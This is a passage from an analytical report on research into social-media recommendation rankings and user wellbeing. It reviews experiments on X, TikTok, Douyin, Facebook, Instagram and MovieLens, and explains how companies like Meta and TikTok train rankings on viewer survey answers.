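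To see where the mismatch came from, Epstein and colleagues recorded what people did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41). The posts they replied to matched much less well (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to object.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a like counts as one point, the 6.8 replies in every 100 actions would add 184 points at that weight, while the likes could add at most 93. If the ranking still worked that way in 2024, someone who often argued with posts she hated would have raised the scores of similar posts in her own feed.

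This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had labelled records of only 961 actions by 149 people, including about 65 replies at that rate, and they did not test whether replying changes a person's feed. A person's values are also an imperfect guide to what she wants to read. Someone who cares about nature may open X mainly for football. Even so, the results for likes and reposts suggest that not all engagement is equally suspect, and that a company could bring its ranking closer to people's stated values just by changing the weight it gives each kind of action.

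### Films chosen by ratings or by actions

Changing what a model learns from can also change how people use a service without clearly making them more satisfied. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users of the film site MovieLens to one of six recommenders. The experiment ran for about six months in 2017 and followed each user for a month.

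Two of the recommenders used matrix factorisation models trained on different data. One predicted how many stars a user would give a film. The other predicted whether the user would take a positive action, such as clicking for details, saving the film to a wishlist or giving it at least four stars. A third recommender blended the two predictions and adjusted the mix as users responded.

| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Blend |
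|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction in the survey | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

The model trained on actions roughly doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page, but it raised the rate of negative ones, such as low ratings and clicks on "not interested", even more. The number of positive actions for every negative one was therefore lower with the actions model (2.8) than with the ratings model (3.7). People also browsed 74% more pages of recommendations, so a company that counted only clicks and page views would have judged the actions model a great success.

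The survey found no significant difference in satisfaction. This is weak evidence that there was none, because only about 60 people per recommender answered each question. A survey of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.5 standard deviations or more, a large effect. The slightly higher average for the actions model could easily be chance, and the survey could have missed a real difference in either direction.

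Zhao and colleagues nevertheless warn against optimising for actions alone, partly because the users who browsed most were the least satisfied. They may have found browsing tedious, or kept browsing because they hadn't found anything they liked. Either way, a high page count is weak evidence that the recommendations are good. The blend kept most of the extra positive actions while adding much less browsing, though it didn't noticeably raise satisfaction either.

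The actions model's one clear advantage in the survey was that users thought it balanced old and new films better. The experiment's results may not carry over to video apps, because people don't watch anything on MovieLens and the study counted three and a half stars out of five as a "low" rating.

### Videos that people reported regretting

An average can hide a small number of very bad recommendations. *YouTube Regrets* (2021), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected examples through a browser extension with a button for reporting any YouTube video the user regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 volunteers installed the extension, and 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos. The reports included a false story about election fraud and a sexual parody of *Toy Story*.

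YouTube's recommendations led to 71% of the videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported regretting. Mozilla also cites a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations account for at least 70% of watch time, so this share is about what one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others. Comparing the rates of regret is more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached by searching.

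That difference doesn't by itself show a fault in the recommender. People who search for a video have some idea of what they will get, so they should regret fewer of the videos they watch, whatever the quality of the recommendations. Viewers may also be more willing to report a video that YouTube recommended than one they searched for, particularly when they are using an extension built to investigate YouTube's recommendations.

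The volunteers were the study's main weakness, as Mozilla partly acknowledges. They had chosen to install a tool from a campaign that had criticised YouTube since 2019, so they probably differed from ordinary viewers in what they watched and what they objected to. Fewer than one in twenty reported anything. Mozilla also stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, which removes many hours without reports and raises the rates. The figures therefore don't measure how often a typical viewer regrets a video.

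The reports are more useful as evidence of what people object to. Research assistants watched about a third of the videos and judged that, under YouTube's own rules, only 12% of the total should not be on the site or should not be recommended. If they were right, removing every such video would still leave most of the regrets. In 43% of the cases where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had been watching beforehand, the recommended video was unrelated. One person was listening to Art Garfunkel when YouTube suggested a video about a biased debate moderator.

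### Feeds without personalisation

Researchers can switch personalisation off and ask people how they find the service, instead of asking about single items. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a study from the University of Amsterdam, followed 88 TikTok users through a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. The participants filled in a survey every day and sent screenshots of their recorded use.

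In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They regulated their use better but enjoyed it less. The study compared each participant's two weeks, which makes good use of a small sample. But everyone had the weeks in the same order and there was no control group, so anything else that changed in the second week, including tiredness with daily surveys, could have affected the results. Participants also knew what had changed, and knowing that they were testing a duller feed may have led them to watch their own behavior more closely.

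A larger trial with a control group suggests the same thing. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a conference talk, described a trial in which some of about 700 users switched off personalisation for two weeks while the rest used TikTok as normal. This appears to be the second study in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025), which has results for 612 users in the European Union. Switching personalisation off reduced problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control or that disrupts their lives. It also made the feed seem less responsive to what they liked.

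Masciantonio and Gugushvili found no measurable effect on mental health. If the two groups were of equal size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 SD, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, they found that people who thought TikTok adapted well to them tended to be in a better mood. This could be because good recommendations improve people's mood or because people in a better mood judge their recommendations more favorably.

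Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere have run longer experiments on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Gao (2022) registered the first in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*. A later one, planned by Gao, Gao and colleagues in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Both had a control group, a group that logged out of their accounts to stop the personalisation, and a group that gave up Douyin altogether. In the later experiment, participants could still watch as guests after logging out. They earned 10 yuan for each week they followed the rules, and a program checked eight times a day whether they had logged in.

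*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports the results of four weeks under these conditions. Compared with the control group, people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks, rated their efficiency at work or study higher, and thought less well of the app. People who had stopped using Douyin entirely went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health was worse than the control group's, which surprised the researchers.

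Four weeks of a duller Douyin seem to have changed people's habits more than four weeks without it. People with the duller version may have got used to opening the app, watching a little and leaving, while those banned from it had only waited for the ban to end. Or Douyin's recommendations for people with the duller version may have become worse after a month without new data. Gao and colleagues evidently took this second possibility seriously, since they planned to ask participants whether the recommendations had declined. Worse recommendations would also explain why people thought less of the app.

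Logging out changes the personalisation, but it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow and their friends' messages, which could cause some of the drop in use.

### Enjoyment, control and approval

TikTok users enjoyed a personalised feed more but controlled their use of it less, and Twitter users read far more of a ranked feed whose political posts they said they didn't want. These results are easier to reconcile if satisfaction has at least three parts rather than one. Enjoyment is how pleasant viewers find the content while watching it. Control is whether they use the service in the way they intend and for as long as they intend. Approval is whether, on reflection, they want to see such content and think well of the service that shows it.

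The woman with the dripping tap may have thoroughly enjoyed the clips about the celebrity quarrel. But she had little control over her viewing, since she had meant to stop at ten and didn't, and she would have said no if asked whether she wanted more clips like that. A less personalised feed might have shown her a stranger's holiday and a dance she didn't care for. She would have enjoyed it less and thought the app had got worse, but she would have gone to bed on time.

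Whether she would be better off without personalisation depends on how much enjoyment she would lose, as the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues can illustrate. On the "more moreish" feed in the previous section, she got 20 units of enjoyment from the first ten items and gave up 19 units by staying for 19 items, which left her 1 unit ahead. Suppose that switching off personalisation lowers the moreishness of the feed from 0.9 to 0.5, so that she watches only 11 items, and lowers the value of the first ten to 1.5 units each. Her enjoyment drops to 15 units, but she gives up only 11, so she ends up 4 units ahead. If each of those ten items were worth only 1.2 units, she would be 1 unit ahead, as before. If they were worth less than that, she would be better off with the personalised feed, even though it keeps her watching for longer.

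Which feed scores higher can therefore depend on the survey question a company chooses. The Amsterdam results suggest that the more personalised feed would score higher if TikTok asked people each day how much they had enjoyed the app, while the less personalised feed would score higher if it asked whether they had used the app as they intended. A short survey about a single video can measure enjoyment or approval, but it measures control poorly, because people usually lose control in the course of an evening of videos, each of which may be pleasant.

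People's choices after trying both feeds would be better evidence than either answer, since they would know what they were giving up. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a planned trial with 1,200 Douyin users that could provide such evidence. The trial gives people reasons to switch personalisation off and records whether they do. The researchers expected some to switch it back on later, and included survey questions to find out whether those people had misjudged how much they would miss it or had given in to temptation.

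## Effects on mood, mental health and regretted time

Most experiments on social media and wellbeing test what happens when people stop using an app. Quitting removes the app's ranking, but also friends' messages and everything else in the app, so any change in mood may have little to do with the ranking.

Experiments that leave people on an app and change only the feed are better tests of ranking, but they are rarer. In the two described in earlier sections, switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds had no significant effect on wellbeing, and turning off TikTok's personalisation had no measurable effect on mental health.

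### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. The participants' wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) compares this result with those of later experiments.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest, the control group, could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Because everyone gave up the app for a while, both groups knew what kind of study they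 were in, so one group was less likely to try harder than the other to give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

Afterwards, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook for the extra five weeks improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 planned outcomes, most of them political.

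These effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect.

In phone-tracking data from more than a quarter of the participants, people who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. People who left Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using one app with using others, and giving up feeds altogether could have a larger benefit than it measured.

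Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did had been willing to give up the app for $25 a week. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but under the project's terms, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

In the Douyin experiment described in the previous section, by contrast, people who gave up the app for four weeks ended up with worse mental health than the control group. The two studies differed in country, app and questionnaire, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

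Evidence from Facebook's early years also suggests that ranking doesn't cause all of social media's harm to mental health. Allcott and colleagues cite Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread across US colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranked feed can't have been the cause. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that students compared themselves unfavourably with others, which they could do by looking at one another's profiles.

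### Time that people would rather not have spent

People can regret the time they spend on an app even if it doesn't make them unhappy. Economists divide addiction into habit formation and self-control problems, which they can measure separately. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person plans to cut down and then doesn't.

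*Digital addiction* describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An Android app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

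To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used them, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which people who trusted themselves to stop on time would have no reason to do.

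The researchers then fitted a model of people's choices to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction the limits achieved, so the figure depends heavily on the model. The estimates also varied widely between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

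Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. The strong complaint against these services depends on this kind of misjudgement, which the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out.

The experiment included Instagram among other apps, and many participants wanted help using such apps less. Zuckerberg doubted in court that addiction explains heavy use of Instagram. Whether to call the participants' difficulty addiction depends partly on the definition. The main American manual of psychiatric disorders recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction but doesn't list social media addiction.

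People can overuse an app and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

Paying people to cut down raised their overall wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because they concentrated better and felt less distracted. It didn't significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limits raised wellbeing by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance.

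The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking. The figure may also have changed since 2020, because short videos have become much more common. The researchers call for more work on how to tell engaging features from addictive ones.

### Using an app while wishing it didn't exist

Researchers usually estimate an app's value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue that this can be misleading, because being the only person without an app may be worse than nobody having it.

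In 2023, researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three conditions. The students had a financial reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine what they were paid and whether they had to deactivate their accounts.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users' average answer | Instagram users' average answer |
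|---|---|---|
| Only the student | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked the other participants at the university to leave for pay | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In the third condition, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have everyone, including themselves, off the platform. When asked why they still used it, they most often mentioned fear of missing out.

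The averages can be combined to estimate what that fear is worth. Let *u*(on) be what a student gets from using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(off) what she gets from being off it while others use it. A world without TikTok counts as zero. Then:

price for leaving alone = *u*(on) − *u*(off)

value of TikTok's existence = *u*(on)

With the TikTok averages, *u*(on) is −$24 and the price for quitting while others stay is $55, so *u*(off) is −$79. Using TikTok leaves the average student $24 worse off than if it didn't exist, but being the only one off it would leave her $79 worse off, so she stays even if she has no trouble with self-control.

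These students' choices fit Zuckerberg's assumption about time spent if "valuable" means better than being left out, but not if it means the platform improves their lives.

The results have some weaknesses. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and Instagram survey respondents put the chance of that at about 45%. However, those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more than those who agreed.

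The researchers also repeated the experiment with map apps, to check whether students were just expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones. Students put a large positive value on the existence of these apps.

Students are trapped because other people use TikTok, so a better ranking wouldn't necessarily free them. They might value TikTok more with a different feed, but the experiment didn't test this, because they could choose only between TikTok as it was and no TikTok.

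### Five new rankings on three platforms

The most extensive test of ranking itself is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which compared five alternative rankings in people's own Facebook, X and Reddit feeds over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Three of the rankings came from a competition judged by academics, and the team chose the other two, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded.

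Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When someone opened one of the sites, the extension collected roughly the first 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which returned a changed feed half a second later. The control group's posts went through the same server but were returned unchanged, so the delay couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The main sample consists of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

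The five rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments higher if software rated them highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved insults, threats and moral outrage lower.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that went against common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
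- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources, matched to the person's interests, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed.

The table shows how each group changed compared with the control group. Time is in minutes a day, and the last two columns are in standard deviations.

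| Ranking | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time | Experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068 | −0.016 |

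The experiment measured wellbeing by asking participants how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Across all five rankings, the average change was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. If the new rankings had improved wellbeing by as much as leaving Facebook did in 2020, the experiment would probably have detected it.

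But the new rankings affected only a small part of what people saw. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, while about half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. Their phones still showed the usual feeds. The experiment is good evidence that changing those few minutes does little for wellbeing, but much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the rest of their time on social media. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since people would have a reason to write different posts.

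The new rankings slightly worsened people's reported experience of the sites, by 0.038 SD on average. The researchers describe this as an increase in negative experiences. But their index combines two good experiences (learning something useful and feeling a meaningful connection) with two bad ones (being affected negatively and seeing content that is bad for the world), so a lower score could also mean fewer good experiences.

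Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts to the feed from accounts people didn't follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other political side may be "kind of a downer". It adds that the rankings had no real period of user testing before the experiment, whereas companies constantly adjust their feeds through A/B tests.

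The paper reports that, for all five rankings together, time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Those figures are almost identical to the ones it gives for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives a rise on X of only about 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. It is therefore safer to rely on the results for the individual rankings than on the combined figures.

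Four of the five rankings increased time spent on X, two of them by a statistically significant amount, and the team doesn't know why. X's own feed evidently didn't maximize the time these people spent on the site, at least on a computer. A company that rejects a gentler feed because it expects to lose engagement may not have tested whether engagement would fall.

The rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD, a small step towards what most of them were designed to do. The experiment shows that replacing engagement with another worthy aim can leave people enjoying the service slightly less. It doesn't show what a ranking designed for viewer satisfaction would do, because none of those tested had that aim.

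### Hiding toxic posts

An earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski found that toxic posts increase engagement, and Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence. So a feed that ranks by engagement will tend to favour them. If these posts also upset people, hiding them should improve mental health.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found the opposite. They followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid posts and comments for six weeks if software predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. The rest of the page moved up to fill the gap, so nothing showed that a post was missing. Some people in the control group had no posts hidden, and others had a similar share hidden at random.

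Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard screening questionnaires, by 0.15 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts in general doesn't seem to be the cause.

The researchers think that people lost touch with what others around them were saying and arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts and organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics more than personal ties.

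Most of the political posts with a recognisable affiliation that the filter hid came from the user's own side. People in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues objected mainly to attacks on their own side, so a filter that removes anything rude may hide posts that people would have chosen to keep.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, because hiding some posts on a computer had more than twice the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. With 664 participants, the plausible range runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and the true effect may well be near the bottom. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved toxic posts lower for many more people and for longer, and wellbeing didn't change. Both results can be right, because people can still scroll down to a demoted post and the two experiments used different questionnaires. The finding needs repeating before a company acts on it.

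The researchers don't conclude that services should stop moderating. They cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes, which benefits people other than the viewer. They suggest that services could put warnings on toxic posts and let viewers decide whether to open them, or moderate friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

### Surveys of heavy users and company documents

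Surveys can produce much more alarming figures than these experiments. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* and classed 27% of them as "highly likely addicted". The share was 39% among those aged 18 to 24.

The survey asked about six signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers put people in the top group if they scored 3 or more on at least four signs, or if they agreed that they were addicted. Excluding people who qualified only because they agreed they were addicted, the share would have been 23%. In the 2020 experiment on self-control, 41% of participants often or always had at least one sign of more severe smartphone addiction. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs researchers choose, and they are not diagnoses.

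The researchers also obtained usable TikTok records from 107 participants. Those classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for longer and opened the app more often, but a model trained on the records was only moderately good at identifying them, because many people watch a lot without the distress or disruption that defines addiction. A company therefore can't reliably tell from watch time alone which of its users are addicted.

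A survey taken at one time also can't show whether heavy use makes people unhappy or unhappy people use TikTok more. In the 2020 election study, researchers compared estimates from the usual correlational methods with the results of their experiment on the same people. The correlational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, so readers can't correct for this by assuming that surveys always exaggerate.

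Lawsuits have provided another kind of evidence by making internal company documents public. The Instagram "milestones" that the jury saw in Los Angeles show that the company tracked time spent, but they don't show how that time affected anyone. Company studies that asked users about their wellbeing could be more informative, because companies can use records and run experiments that outsiders can't.

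Internal company research quoted in lawsuits is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Lawyers pick the passages that help their case, and the company can do the same. Outsiders often can't see the full questionnaire, how many people answered or which results the company left out. An internal finding of harm shows what managers knew, which may matter more to a court than the exact size of the effect.

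### Young women and minors

These experiments provide little evidence about minors, because the participants were adults or college students. The closest evidence comes from the 2020 election study, where leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of the youngest women, aged 18 to 24, by 0.111 SD. The estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

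That result fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people aged 35 and over.

Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The effect of leaving Instagram for that age group, measured with a different questionnaire, was about 17% as large. This doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the rise, because one person leaving for five weeks is very different from a whole generation growing up with the app.

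In the experiment on self-control, the main effects were similar for participants under 30, whose average age was 24. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, which would make overuse worse. They add that teenagers may benefit more, because many rely on these apps for entertainment and friendship. The experiment included nobody under 18, so it can't show whether the added harm or the added benefit is larger. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google in Los Angeles can't show this either, because it concerned one young woman's experience.

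## Training the ranking on viewers' survey answers

None of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was designed to show people what they would rate highly, but several companies now run rankings partly designed to do so. YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou survey a small sample of viewers about individual videos, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions in ranking. Because answers are so scarce, the result depends heavily on how the company turns them into predictions for every viewer and video.

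### Which viewings get a survey

Each day, Meta shows a one-question survey in the feed during a random sample of viewing sessions on Facebook Reels, its short-video service. Random selection matters because a survey that people had to look for would attract mostly those with strong feelings.

Companies also have to decide whether to ask about videos that people skipped. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys by Meta that could follow any recommended video, watched or skipped. Li and colleagues explain that Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so that people judge something they have seen. This should produce better-informed answers, but it leaves the model with no survey data on videos that people reject within a few seconds, which it still has to score.

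### What the question asks

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Meta has tried several questions. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three of them in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, each with five possible answers:

- **Interest Matching** asked to what extent the video matched the person's interests (58,872 answers).
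- **Worth Your Time** asked whether the video was worth the person's time (76,263 answers).
- **Retentive Relevance** asked how likely the person was to return to the app for more posts like this one (63,708 answers).

The woman with the dripping tap might give these questions quite different answers. She has no interest in plumbing and won't need another tap video, so she would rate the one she watched low on the first and third questions, even though it was completely worth her time. The celebrity quarrel matches her interests, and she knows she will probably be back for more tomorrow, but she would say it was barely worth her time. A ranking trained on the first or third question would favour the quarrel, while one trained on the second would favour the tap video.

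Average answers to Retentive Relevance, the question about coming back for more, correlated moderately with those to Worth Your Time (0.63) and Interest Matching (0.58). For practical subjects such as do-it-yourself, the correlation was stronger with Worth Your Time (0.69) than with Interest Matching (0.55). For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it was stronger with Interest Matching (0.65) than with Worth Your Time (0.51).

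Bakhshi and colleagues then tested which survey answers helped predict whether someone would return the next day. A model given people's recent activity but no survey answers was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the Retentive Relevance answer raised this to 83.0%. Adding Worth Your Time left it at 78.0%, and adding Interest Matching raised it to 78.2%, a gain that could be due to chance.

It is not very surprising that asking people whether they will come back helps predict whether they do. More interestingly, the other two answers added nothing to the prediction. One video is a small part of a day's viewing, so even a very good one may not affect whether someone opens the app tomorrow. People may also return to things they don't think are worth their time. Either way, a company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits will end up asking about return visits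 instead of what the video was worth.

### Correcting for who answers

Answering surveys is optional, and viewers who answer differ from those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large recommender at Google whose users answered about 2% of surveys. Response rates were higher where ratings were higher, so a model trained on the raw answers would tend to overestimate satisfaction.

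The usual remedy works like the correction for rarely shown videos. Each answer gets a weight of one divided by the probability that this person would answer a survey about this item. In an invented example, a service shows 10,000 surveys to each of two groups:

| Viewers | Surveys shown | Answers | High ratings | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen to answer | 10,000 | 300 | 240 | 33.3 |
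| Reluctant to answer | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

In the raw data, 290 of the 400 answers are high ratings, or 72.5%. With the weights, the keen group's high ratings count as 8,000 and the reluctant group's as 5,000, out of 20,000, which gives 65%.

To find the weights, Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one network to predict both the rating and the chance that a viewer would answer. Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, they trained the second prediction on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then scaled it back to the true rate. They also capped the weights so that a few answers from very reluctant people couldn't dominate, though this left some bias in place. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing, and the improvement was larger among people who rarely answered surveys.

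TikTok makes a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of surveys someone has answered before is one of the best predictors of whether they will answer another. Given one video that got the answer "I don't like it" and one that didn't, TikTok's uncorrected model picked out the disliked video 74% of the time, and the corrected model 77%. Among the quarter of viewers least likely to answer, the correction raised the figure from 71% to about 86%.

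The correction can only account for differences between viewers that the company can observe. Suppose 10,000 viewers look identical in the data, and half of them liked a video. If 3% of those who liked it answer the survey and 1% of the others do, the company gets 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones. Because it can't tell the viewers apart, it gives every answer the same weight and concludes that 75% of them liked the video. People who tap any answer to get rid of the survey cause a different problem, which Yu and colleagues list as unsolved.

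An A/B test doesn't remove the bias. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that the people who choose to answer can differ between the two groups. If a new feed annoys some people so much that they stop answering surveys, the average rating can rise even though nobody is happier. TikTok therefore also weights the answers when it compares test groups. In one test, the share of answers in which viewers called a video sexual fell by 1.44% without the weights and by 3.9% with them.

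### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

Meta collects only a few thousand survey answers each day, too few for a network with a billion parameters to learn much from, so it puts a small model on top of its main ranking model. The main model has already learned from an enormous number of viewings to predict how likely someone is to finish, like or share a video. The small model only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers. To reduce noise, Meta converts the five-point answers to yes or no.

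The two candidates from the section on ranking can show how this works. Video A had a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a share, and video B had a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a share. Suppose that fitting the small model to past answers gives

*z* = 20 × P(like) + 60 × P(share) − 1.55

P(high rating) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The chance of a high rating is 0.3 for A (*z* = −0.85) and 0.7 for B (*z* = 0.85). Only three numbers come from the survey, so a few thousand answers would be plenty.

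The company can use this small model to learn how strongly a like or a share indicates satisfaction, which it couldn't learn from the log. But the model would do badly with the tap video, which the woman valued without liking or sharing it. To help the model recognise such videos, Meta adds features that describe the content and the viewer's behaviour and interests.

Meta calls this the User True Interest Survey model, and published its results in January 2026. Meta had previously used rules of thumb to judge which videos matched a person's interests, but viewers agreed with only 48.3% of those matches. The survey model raised this share, known as precision, to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers said matched their interests, up from 45.4%.

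### A new term in the ranking score

In the invented service, the score was expected watch seconds + 100 × P(like) + 400 × P(share). The company now adds 40 × P(high rating):

| Video | Old score | P(high rating) | Survey term | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 0.3 | 12 | 56 |
| B | 36 | 0.7 | 28 | 64 |

B now comes first, although its predicted watch time is 18 seconds shorter. The two videos would tie at a weight of 20, and any higher weight puts B first. A weight of 40 means that the company values a guaranteed high rating as much as 40 seconds of watching. The company can use the survey to improve its estimate of P(high rating), but not to determine what a high rating is worth.

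TikTok's published formula also adds a weighted sum of survey predictions to the scores for likes, follows and other actions. Some of the predictions are for unfavorable answers, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that a video is violent or spammy, so they presumably have negative weights.

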